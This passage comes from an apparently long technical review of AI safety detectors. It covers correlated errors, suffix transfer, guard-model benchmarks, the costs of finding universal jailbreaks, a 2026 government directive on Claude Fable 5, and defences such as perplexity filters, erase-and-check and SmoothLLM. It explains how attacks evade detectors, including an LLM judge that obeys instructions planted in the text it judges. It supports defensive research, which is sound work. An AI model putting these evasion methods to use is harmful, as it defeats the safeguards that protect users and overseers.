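| None | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| As expected by chance | 4 | 36 | 6 | 54 |
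| Complete | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

If B and C err independently, C passes 10% of the 40 insertions that B passes, so 4 get past both. If an operator already runs A and C, adding B stops all ten of the insertions that get past them in the first case, six in the second and none in the third. In the third case B still uses computing time and may block harmless texts. Another detector therefore helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the detectors already in place.

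Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. If $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the shares of insertions that pass each detector, and $\rho$ is the correlation between passing one and passing the other, the share that passes both is

$$p_{BC} = p_B\,p_C + \rho\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)\,p_C(1-p_C)}$$

In the example, this is $0.04 + 0.147\rho$. It reaches its maximum of 0.10 when $\rho$ is about 0.41, so a correlation that sounds moderate is enough to make B useless.

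Developers can't judge the overlap between two detectors from how different they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models both answered wrong on one dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike for models from the same company or with the same design, but also for more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how varied a set of models is.

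Different kinds of detectors sometimes make different errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares small text classifiers with a general language model acting as a judge. On one set of attacks meant to hijack a model's task, the judge ranked an attack above a harmless text 90.9% of the time, compared with 62% for Prompt Guard 2 and 42% for another classifier. The small classifiers relied on literal wording and missed attacks phrased in innocent language. However, the judge partly obeyed instructions in the text it was judging. Adding one such instruction made it miss 31 attacks it had previously caught, but caused no new misses by the small classifiers.

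The formula assumes that the insertions are fixed, but an attacker who searches against all the detectors at once can find different ones. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model separately, all six failed on the same 47% of requests. When they attacked the six as one system, it failed on 57%, still lower than the 65% for the best single safeguard. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone. The errors also depend on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attempts from one kind of search and 19% from another, although the second used about a thirtieth as many trials.

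### What remains unexplained

Word weights explain why good words work on many emails, but a neural network has no fixed weight for each word. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent inside four chat models. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each model and tested every suffix on the other requests. The suffixes targeted the models' own refusals, so the results may not hold for separate detectors.

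Similar meaning explained little. How closely two requests resembled each other accounted for less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred between them. A better predictor was the suffix's effect along the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. If $v$ is that direction, and $a$ and $a'$ are the activations without and with the suffix, the push is

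$$\Delta = a^{\top}v - a'^{\top}v$$

Suffixes with a large push transferred more often, and requests that started with a low value of $a^{\top}v$ were easier to attack. Similarly, a good word list works on any email close enough to the threshold, although its total weight is fixed, whereas a suffix's push can vary between requests.

This account doesn't explain why a search on one request so often finds a suffix with a large push on others. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on different ones. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes that the search had optimised less well sometimes transferred better. They transferred to other requests 51.3% of the time on the chat model Mistral-7B, but less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. *AnchorRep* attributes this transfer to insufficient safety training. But Ball and colleagues found a fair amount of transfer on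 a larger Vicuna model and on Llama 2, which they describe as one of the harder models to jailbreak.

Transfer between models is similarly hard to explain. Chang and colleagues repeated one training run with the same data, in the same order, from the same starting parameters. The new models' weaknesses were only slightly more similar to the original's than were those of models trained with a different data order and different starting parameters. Tiny differences in how the hardware performs calculations can make such runs diverge, but the experiment doesn't show how these differences determine which jailbreaks work.

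## How detector robustness is measured and what tests have found

Every evasion rate depends on what the researchers count as a success. The loosest definition accepts any text that gets past the detector. A stricter one also requires a useful answer from the protected model:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{useful answer} \mid \text{pass})$$

If 80% of altered requests get past a detector but only 15% of those produce a useful answer, the attack succeeds 12% of the time. Tests that run a detector without the model it protects measure only how often requests get past the detector.

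### What evasion does to the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers got worse under two methods of evading detectors built by the AI company Anthropic. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the company's model Claude Opus 4 fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one method and 49% under the other.

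Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the two methods preserved about 15% and 49% of the model's advantage over guessing. They could still score equally on a test that only checked whether the text got past the detector. Cunningham and colleagues were also worried by the gap between the methods, because it suggests that attackers could find others that evade the detector with less damage to the answer.

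Real attackers want detailed answers to open questions, which are harder to score than multiple-choice answers. To grade detailed answers, Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each target question and count how many each answer met. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

An attack may get a single harmful answer by luck, so the test also measured how many of eight target questions the same attack succeeded on. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five, and a separate result showed whether any attack succeeded on all eight.

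### Tests of guard models on their own

Most published tests of guard models leave out the model being protected. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested 13 guard models, and the chat model Mistral 7B with two different sets of instructions, on 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. Many did well on unaltered prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, missed only one of the 100 unsafe prompts. But most of the models failed against simple alterations or against attacks designed to overcome chat models' refusals. A single added token, found by automated search, fooled them 44.5% of the time on average.

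Bassani and Sanchez point out that evading a guard does not necessarily produce an unsafe answer, so their 44.5% is not the success rate against a whole system. To measure that rate, they would have had to send the altered prompts to a protected model and grade its answers.

Testing safe prompts as well showed why some guards appeared robust. When the researchers put the unsafe prompts into a well-known jailbreak template, IBM's Granite Guardian 3 2B caught all 100, which would be a perfect score in a test that used only unsafe prompts. But it also flagged all 100 safe prompts in the same template. When the researchers reworded the template but kept its logic, the guard missed up to 98 of the 100 unsafe prompts. It had apparently learned to recognise the template's wording, perhaps because the template or something similar was in its training data.

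In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

Accuracy here includes harmless prompts that a guard correctly allowed. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allows nearly everything would therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. The share of harmful prompts that each guard caught can be calculated from Young's totals. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

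| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

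The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real. But Llama Guard 3 8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent 26-point loss comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts.

Llama Guard 3 8B's low detection rate in Young's test also seems to contradict Bassani and Sanchez, who found that it caught 99 of 100 unsafe prompts, but the two tests used different kinds of prompts. About three quarters of Young's harmful prompts came from jailbreak collections, while Bassani and Sanchez's unaltered prompts made dangerous requests in plain words. Fomin found a similar contrast for Llama Guard, which caught openly harmful requests far more often than jailbreaks.

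### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its test items were in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering those items, so the score does not measure how it would do on others. Jailbreak collections are especially prone to contamination because developers look for jailbreaks to train on, and the public collections are an obvious source.

Young suspects contamination but says the results can't prove it. The new prompts tended to place a request in a professional setting, such as research or business, whereas many public prompts stated the harmful aim openly. Guards may have missed the new prompts because this style was harder to detect. Young also wrote the prompts in styles that seemed likely to work, and with only 145 of them, the margin of error is 8.2 percentage points.

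Some of the labels are debatable too. One of Young's examples of a new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Many people would want a chat assistant to answer that. If a guard allows it, the test may count a reasonable decision as a failure.

A better test of contamination would keep the style and difficulty the same and change only whether the guard could have seen the prompts before. Bassani and Sanchez came closer by rewording a known template without changing its logic. Their test doesn't prove that the exact template was in the training data, since a guard could have learned the same wording from similar attacks. Either way, the score on the original template would poorly predict how the guard handles a new version.

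### Results also depend on how the test runs

Changing a guard model's instructions can change its measured accuracy. Young tested five guards, each with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Using a different template could therefore change how guards rank.

Two guards sometimes answered the prompt as a chat assistant would instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%, and some of these answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have blocked. Young used a program to find these cases by looking for long conversational replies, and checked only a sample by hand. An operator can limit the damage by accepting only a valid label from the guard and treating anything else as an error. The operator must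 then decide whether an error should block the request, which will also stop more harmless text, or let it through, which gives attackers a reason to cause errors.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares the same attacks on protected models under different operating conditions. It concludes that a success rate measured under one standard condition may not reflect weaknesses that appear under others. It remains unclear which conditions a test should include to represent real use.

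### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

A fixed set of attacks gives every detector the same test, which makes comparisons easy. The usual score is an average over the set, but an attacker needs only one attempt to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Bassani and Sanchez put each of 100 unsafe prompts into 84 public jailbreak templates. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting texts, but every prompt got past it in at least one template. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives a 99.99% chance of at least one miss per prompt for $p = 0.1$ and $k = 84$. Real attempts are not independent, because a detector that catches one template will often catch similar ones. This is probably why a few guards missed few prompts even when the attacker could choose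 the best template for each one. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, for example, missed only one of the 100 prompts. It also flagged 45% of safe prompts placed in the templates, so its low miss rate came partly from blocking the templates themselves.

Choosing the best of 84 templates is still a weak attack, because the attacker doesn't use the result of one attempt to improve the next. An adaptive attack uses what the attacker knows about the defence. Against a detector, the attacker can use the detector's score to guide a search while checking that the protected model's answer remains useful.

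Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that attacks adapted to each of twelve recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported almost no successes (cited in Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, *Risk Under Pressure*, 2026).

An adaptive test can still overstate robustness, because the testers may not have found the best attack. If $A$ is the set of attacks they tried and $B$ is the set of all attacks open to a real attacker, then

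$$\max_{a \in A} \text{success}(a) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in B} \text{success}(a)$$

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but an attack can fail just because the testers had too little time, skill or computing power. For this reason, Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating the good results in their test as evidence of general robustness. Researchers therefore increasingly report how much effort an attack took as well as how often it worked.

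### Counting queries

The simplest measure of effort is the number of queries. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of requests with 1,000 queries each, and another succeeds on 50% with 20 queries each. The second could succeed much more often than the first if both had only 20 queries. Testers can make the comparison fairer by giving every attack the same query limit and reporting success rates at several limits.

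The choice of query budget can favour one attack over another. Guo and colleagues' limit of 200 queries, for example, made TextFooler look weak. A curve of success rate against query budget avoids this problem. An operator can also use the curve to find the success rate for the number of queries an attacker could make before the operator notices.

Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that people found by the number of queries those people sent. This rate allows comparisons between systems that received different amounts of testing, but it is imprecise when successes are rare. One system's rate was based on two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding one more would have raised it by half.

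### Counting computation

One query can require far more computation than another. An attack that fills in a template needs little beyond the protected model's answer, while an attack that uses gradients may evaluate many candidates before it sends one to the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure effort in arithmetic operations. Processing $L$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes about

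$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations for 250 tokens. The total for an attack includes the target model, any model that helps write the attack, the gradient calculations and the judge that decides whether the answer is harmful.

For each query budget, Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average computation it had used. They then found how much computation the attack needed to succeed on half the requests. If it didn't reach half within the budget, they recorded this amount as infinite, although the attack might have reached half with a larger budget.

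Researchers tested ten chat models without separate detectors, using 200 harmful requests and at most ten queries per request. Measuring computation showed differences between models that were not clear from success rates. With simple templates, the attacks succeeded on 99% of requests for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% for the largest, but the computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose almost threefold, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations.

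Part of this increase, however, occurs only because a larger model uses more computation for every answer. Someone who attacks a hosted system doesn't run the model and pays the provider per query or a flat subscription fee. The measure is more informative when the attacker runs an open model, or when researchers compare attacks on the same target.

The results also depended on the type of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training. After the training, the success rate fell from 98% to 75% for an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, but rose from 36% to 67% for a gradient-based attack. Testing only one of these attacks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the training's overall effect.

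Averages over requests can also hide weak spots. Within a single model, the computation needed for a successful attack varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm. An average therefore overstates the computation an attacker needs in the easiest category.

### Counting expert hours

For attacks that people design, hours of expert work can be a better measure of effort than computation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Testers still broke every system they examined. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not much harder to break. Davies attributed the improvement to developers' work on safeguards.

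Hours of testing are easy to understand as a measure but hard to standardise. A skilled tester may need one hour where a beginner needs fifty, and an attack that took one person a week to find may take the next person minutes to copy. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' tests also reported their own hours. Automated tools make comparison harder, because an expert can leave a search running overnight and spend only a few minutes on it.

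### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, measures robustness in its AI Security Leaderboard by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29, describes tests of four leading models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

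FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, built software that recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions for each model. Requiring success on most requests in a domain keeps one lucky answer from counting as a success, and it reflects what someone would need for help with a multi-step project.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
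|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | More than $14,000 |

The figures for Grok and Gemini estimate the cost of finding an attack that FAR.AI knows exists, while the figures for Claude and GPT are lower limits, which are much less informative. Suppose testing one candidate attack costs $5. If one candidate in 20 works, an attacker trying them at random will spend about $100 on average to find one. If 1,000 candidates all fail, the testers have spent $5,000 and can only conclude that working attacks are rare or absent among candidates of this kind. The true cost of finding one could be $6,000 or $6 million, and a different kind of attack might cost $50 to find.

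FAR.AI ran the same large, representative set of attacks against each model, so its leaderboard has the main weakness of a fixed attack set. FAR.AI notes that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. An expert who can learn from what works could probably find many more jailbreaks, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

For these reasons, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A low price means that FAR.AI's own toolkit found a serious weakness in the model, while a high price shows only that the model withstood the attacks in the test. FAR.AI's accompanying Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a leading model should be able to resist with defences that other developers already use, but a model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

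The prices also apply to whole systems, and each model had its own combination of refusal training, filters and monitors, so the results don't show how much its detectors contributed. The prices describe the one-time cost of finding an attack. If someone publishes a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

Researchers define a universal jailbreak differently. An attack that succeeded on seven of Cunningham and colleagues' eight questions would pass FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, but Cunningham and colleagues would not count it among the attacks that answered every question. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless it also gives the threshold, the list of requests and how much effort the testers made.

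### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how broad a jailbreak was. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

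Fortune (2026) reports that the US government acted because it feared users could circumvent the models' safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that no tester had yet found a universal one. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such attacks.

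The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. This argument concerns how much the jailbreak added to an attacker's abilities, not how many tasks it worked on. A jailbreak that works on only one task could still be dangerous if no other available tool can do it.

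Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. That figure applies to a known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against an attack adapted to it. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that it did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

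Anthropic said the dispute had shown the need for a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools receives the lowest rating, however many tasks it works on. A narrow jailbreak can receive a higher rating than its scores imply if, for example, it reveals a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

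## Perplexity filters, token erasure and random noise

An automated search keeps any token that lowers a detector's score, even if the result doesn't read like ordinary writing. Early searches against language models therefore tended to produce a string of gibberish next to an intact request. A defender can look for the gibberish, remove it, or alter it in the hope that it stops working. Some of these methods come with a certified guarantee, a proof that under stated conditions no insertion up to a stated size can change the detector's decision.

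### How a perplexity filter works

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. As the model reads, it gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity filter blocks any text above a chosen value.

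Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short question probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is $256^{1/4} = 4$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Now suppose someone adds four gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000. The perplexity of all eight tokens is $(256 \times 10^{16})^{1/8} = 200$, and a filter with a limit of 100 would block the text. But if the question had been 12 tokens long, with the same perplexity of 4, the four gibberish tokens would have raised the perplexity of the whole text to only 28. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by computing the perplexity of each short stretch separately. The last four tokens have a perplexity of 10,000 however long the rest of the text is.

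### Why it caught early suffixes and misses fluent text

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses a model's gradients to search for suffixes that get chat models to comply with harmful requests. The suffixes were mostly unreadable. *Breaking the Assumptions* describes a filter by Alon and Kamfonas, who found that nearly 90% of the suffixes had a perplexity above 1,000. A perplexity limit alone also blocked harmless texts, so they added a small classifier that considered both perplexity and length.

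Harmless text can be improbable for many reasons. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) lists perplexities from GPT-2, an early language model: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Here, a typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on instructions hidden in material that Google's model reads, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also cause false alarms.

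Missed attacks are the bigger problem. A jailbreak written in fluent prose has about the same perplexity as harmless fluent prose, so no perplexity threshold can separate them. In the Gemini tests, the filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that produced readable text.

An attacker can also make low perplexity one of the search's goals. When *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this, the attacks almost always got past a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% got past a windowed filter. Giving low perplexity more weight made the attacks stop working, so at that time it conflicted with attack success. Later searches, however, produced natural-looking text that perplexity filters allowed, as Kumar and colleagues note.

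The filter still takes little computation to run. A protected model already computes the necessary probabilities as it processes a prompt, so a well-built filter may add no computation. It is a practical way to remove crude insertions if the operator can tolerate the false alarms. *Baseline Defenses* calls the filter "heavy-handed" when used alone.

### A spam filter that judges messages in parts

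The good words that spammers add to advertisements are ordinary, so they don't necessarily look odd. But the email still contains the advertisement, and a filter that examined the advertisement separately would recognise it.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, built such a filter. It splits each email into parts and treats the email as spam if any part is spam. If $p_j$ is the probability that part $j$ is spam, the probability for the whole email is

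$$p = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_j)$$

An email with one part at 0.9 and another at 0.05 scores 0.905. The good words can't lower the score if they end up in a separate part.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on 36,674 emails, training each filter on older messages and testing it on newer ones. They added up to 500 good words to half the spam, and set the thresholds so that 90% of blocked emails were spam.

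| Filter | Spam caught before the attack | Spam caught with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Split into top and bottom halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |

The attack's effect on an individual email was larger than these figures suggest, because half of the spam contained no added words.

A filter that splits an email down the middle works only if the good words are all in one half. When the researchers scattered them through the message, it caught just 50.6% of spam. The best filter ignored position and sorted words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate email and the rest, then treated each group as a part.

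This filter caught only about 74% of spam when the spammer knew every good word it used and added them all to every spam email, though ordinary filters caught less than 6%. Looking only at the spammy words made the filter immune to added good words, but it then caught at most 75.7% of spam even without an attack, because good words are also useful evidence.

### Erase-and-check, step by step

A filter that splits a message has to guess where the added words are. Erase-and-check, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries every possibility up to a maximum length $d$. It works with any filter that labels a text as harmful or harmless:

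1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove up to $d$ tokens in every way that the assumed placement allows, and run the filter on each shortened version.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags the prompt itself or any shortened version. Otherwise, let it through.

For example, suppose a spammer adds "agenda" and "thesis" to the advertisement "buy cheap watches now", where each word is one token.

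- For a suffix, the method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on. From "buy cheap watches now agenda thesis", the second removal recovers the advertisement.
- For a single block, it removes every run of up to $d$ neighbouring tokens, starting at every position. From "buy agenda thesis cheap watches now", one of these removals takes out exactly the second and third words.
- For scattered tokens, it removes every possible set of up to $d$ tokens. From "buy agenda cheap watches thesis now", one of these sets is "agenda" and "thesis".

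In each case, the filter eventually receives the original advertisement.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let $H(x)$ equal 1 if the filter flags text $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $V_d(x)$ be the set containing $x$ and all its shortened versions. Erase-and-check blocks $x$ if the filter flags anything in this set:

$$EC(x) = \max_{v \in V_d(x)} H(v)$$

Suppose an attacker adds an insertion $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to a request $P$, using a placement that the method covers. Removing $\alpha$ is one of the removals that the method tries, so $P$ is in $V_d(P \oplus \alpha)$. It follows that

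$$EC(P \oplus \alpha) \geq H(P)$$

If the filter flags the bare request, erase-and-check also blocks the request with the insertion added. The proof holds however the attacker found the insertion, so it covers attackers who know everything about the defence.

Across a set of harmful requests, the detection rate under any such attack is at least the filter's detection rate on the unaltered requests. Researchers can therefore measure this certified rate without running any attacks.

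Kumar and colleagues did this with two filters. Llama 2, a chat model that they asked to label each prompt, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. The other 8% have no guarantee, because the filter misses them even without an insertion. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful requests that they had kept for testing.

In suffix mode, erasing up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check allowed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The test was fairly easy because the harmful requests stated their aims openly and the safe ones, written by ChatGPT, were about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. Real users also ask harmless questions about poisons, weapons and hacking, which a filter is more likely to flag.

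### What the extra checks cost

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, where $n$ is greater than $d$, erase-and-check needs $d + 1$ checks for suffixes and

$$1 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{d}(n - \ell + 1) \quad \text{for one block}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i} \quad \text{for scattered tokens}$$

Each check is also another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If a filter made such mistakes in 0.1% of checks, independently each time, the chance of at least one mistake in $c$ checks would be $1 - 0.999^c$. The table gives the results for a prompt of 30 tokens.

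| Insertions covered | Checks | False-positive rate with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | 2% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens | 411 | 34% |
| Up to three scattered tokens | 4,526 | 99% |

Covering 20 scattered tokens in the same prompt would take about a billion checks.

The table overstates the false-positive rates because real checks are not independent. The shortened versions of a prompt are nearly the same text, so a filter that correctly allows a question about solar energy will usually allow it with a word missing. False positives therefore cluster in a few prompts.

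Kumar and colleagues' safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens, and a 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens removed. If each check had independently made mistakes 0.1% of the time, the method would have blocked nearly every safe prompt, but it allowed 119 of 120 (99.2%). This was partly because the researchers had trained DistilBERT to classify shortened safe prompts as safe. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster as the number of checks grew.

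Some mistakes are hard to avoid because removing words can change a prompt's meaning. For example, deleting "weeds without hurting" from "How do I kill weeds without hurting my dog?" leaves "How do I kill my dog?"

Checking prompts also takes time. With DistilBERT on a single data-centre graphics processor, checking a short prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens took an average of 0.3 seconds. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds with up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds with four and 28.11 seconds with six.

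### Removing fewer tokens

An operator who doesn't need the guarantee can run far fewer checks. Kumar and colleagues tested these faster variants against a search that targets the DistilBERT filter. The search reduced the filter's detection rate from 100% to zero by adding 12 tokens.

One variant checks a random sample of the shortened versions, and it detected more than 90% of the altered requests when it sampled 30% of them. Such a sample would include the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged a request with part of the suffix still attached or a few of its own words missing. Another variant repeatedly removes the token whose absence most increases the harm score. After nine rounds, it detected over 94% of the altered requests and flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts.

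These tests probably overstate how robust the variants are, because the search was not an adaptive attack on the complete defence. It optimised its insertions against the filter without accounting for the removals.

Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, split each prompt into sentence-like segments and use a small trained classifier to delete those that look like part of an adversarial suffix. They report that this reduced the success rate of leading suffix attacks to below 4%, even when an attack counted as successful if any one of several suffixes worked. The classifier learned from 419,429 suffixes, all from GCG and two attacks derived from it, so it might not recognise suffixes produced by a different search. The method also leaves the harmful request in place, so the protected model must still refuse it.

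### SmoothLLM's noisy copies

If a filter can recognise a request with only part of a suffix removed, the suffix must be fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that machine-made jailbreaks are also fragile when a few characters change, and they used this to protect a chat model's own refusals:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt, and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
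2. Run the protected model on every copy, and use a classifier to judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. Take the majority verdict, and return one of the answers that agrees with it.

A suffix that works only in its exact form fails on most copies, so the user receives a refusal. An honest question is usually still understandable despite the typos. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports that, in the original tests, the defence reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% when the noise affected 10% of the characters. The defence multiplies the protected model's computation by $N$, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge a small but noticeable loss of normal performance.

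SmoothLLM is a form of randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification that replaces one decision with a vote over many randomly altered copies. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack fails on one copy. If the copies are independent, and a tie counts in the defender's favour, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}p^t(1-p)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% for $p = 0.8$ but only 37% for $p = 0.4$, so voting improves a good defence but weakens a bad one.

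Robey and colleagues needed a lower limit on $p$ to turn this formula into a guarantee. They assumed that a suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. Then $p$ is at least the probability that the noise changes at least $k$ characters of the suffix. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, for example, changing 24 random characters changes ten characters of the suffix on average.

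Voting can also weaken a guarantee. Kumar and colleagues considered a variant of erase-and-check that blocks a prompt only if the filter flags most of its shortened versions, so a single mistaken flag no longer blocks a safe prompt. But this variant can't certify a suffix longer than half the maximum removal, because most of the shortened versions could then still contain part of the suffix, and the filter might not flag them. With removals of up to 20 tokens, the limit is ten.

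### A more realistic assumption for SmoothLLM

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after $k$ changes. They used GCG suffixes and prompts from PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request for another, on two chat models with seven billion parameters. Success rates fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, the success rate after $k$ changes was about

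$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

According to this curve, some attacks succeed no matter how many characters change, so the original assumption is false. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced it with a weaker one, under which an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. If an operator accepts $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the curve gives $k = 6$. In the 240-character example, the attack then fails on a single copy at least 93% of the time, and a vote over ten copies easily exceeds the researchers' target of 95%.

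The curve used in this calculation is an average over many suffixes, but the vote formula requires the probability for a particular suffix. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix survives the noise on one copy in 20, or that one suffix in 20 survives on every copy. No number of votes would stop a suffix of the second kind, and an attacker who can run a search would look for one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, and they warn that their curves may not apply to other models or attacks.

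### Certificates from random deletion

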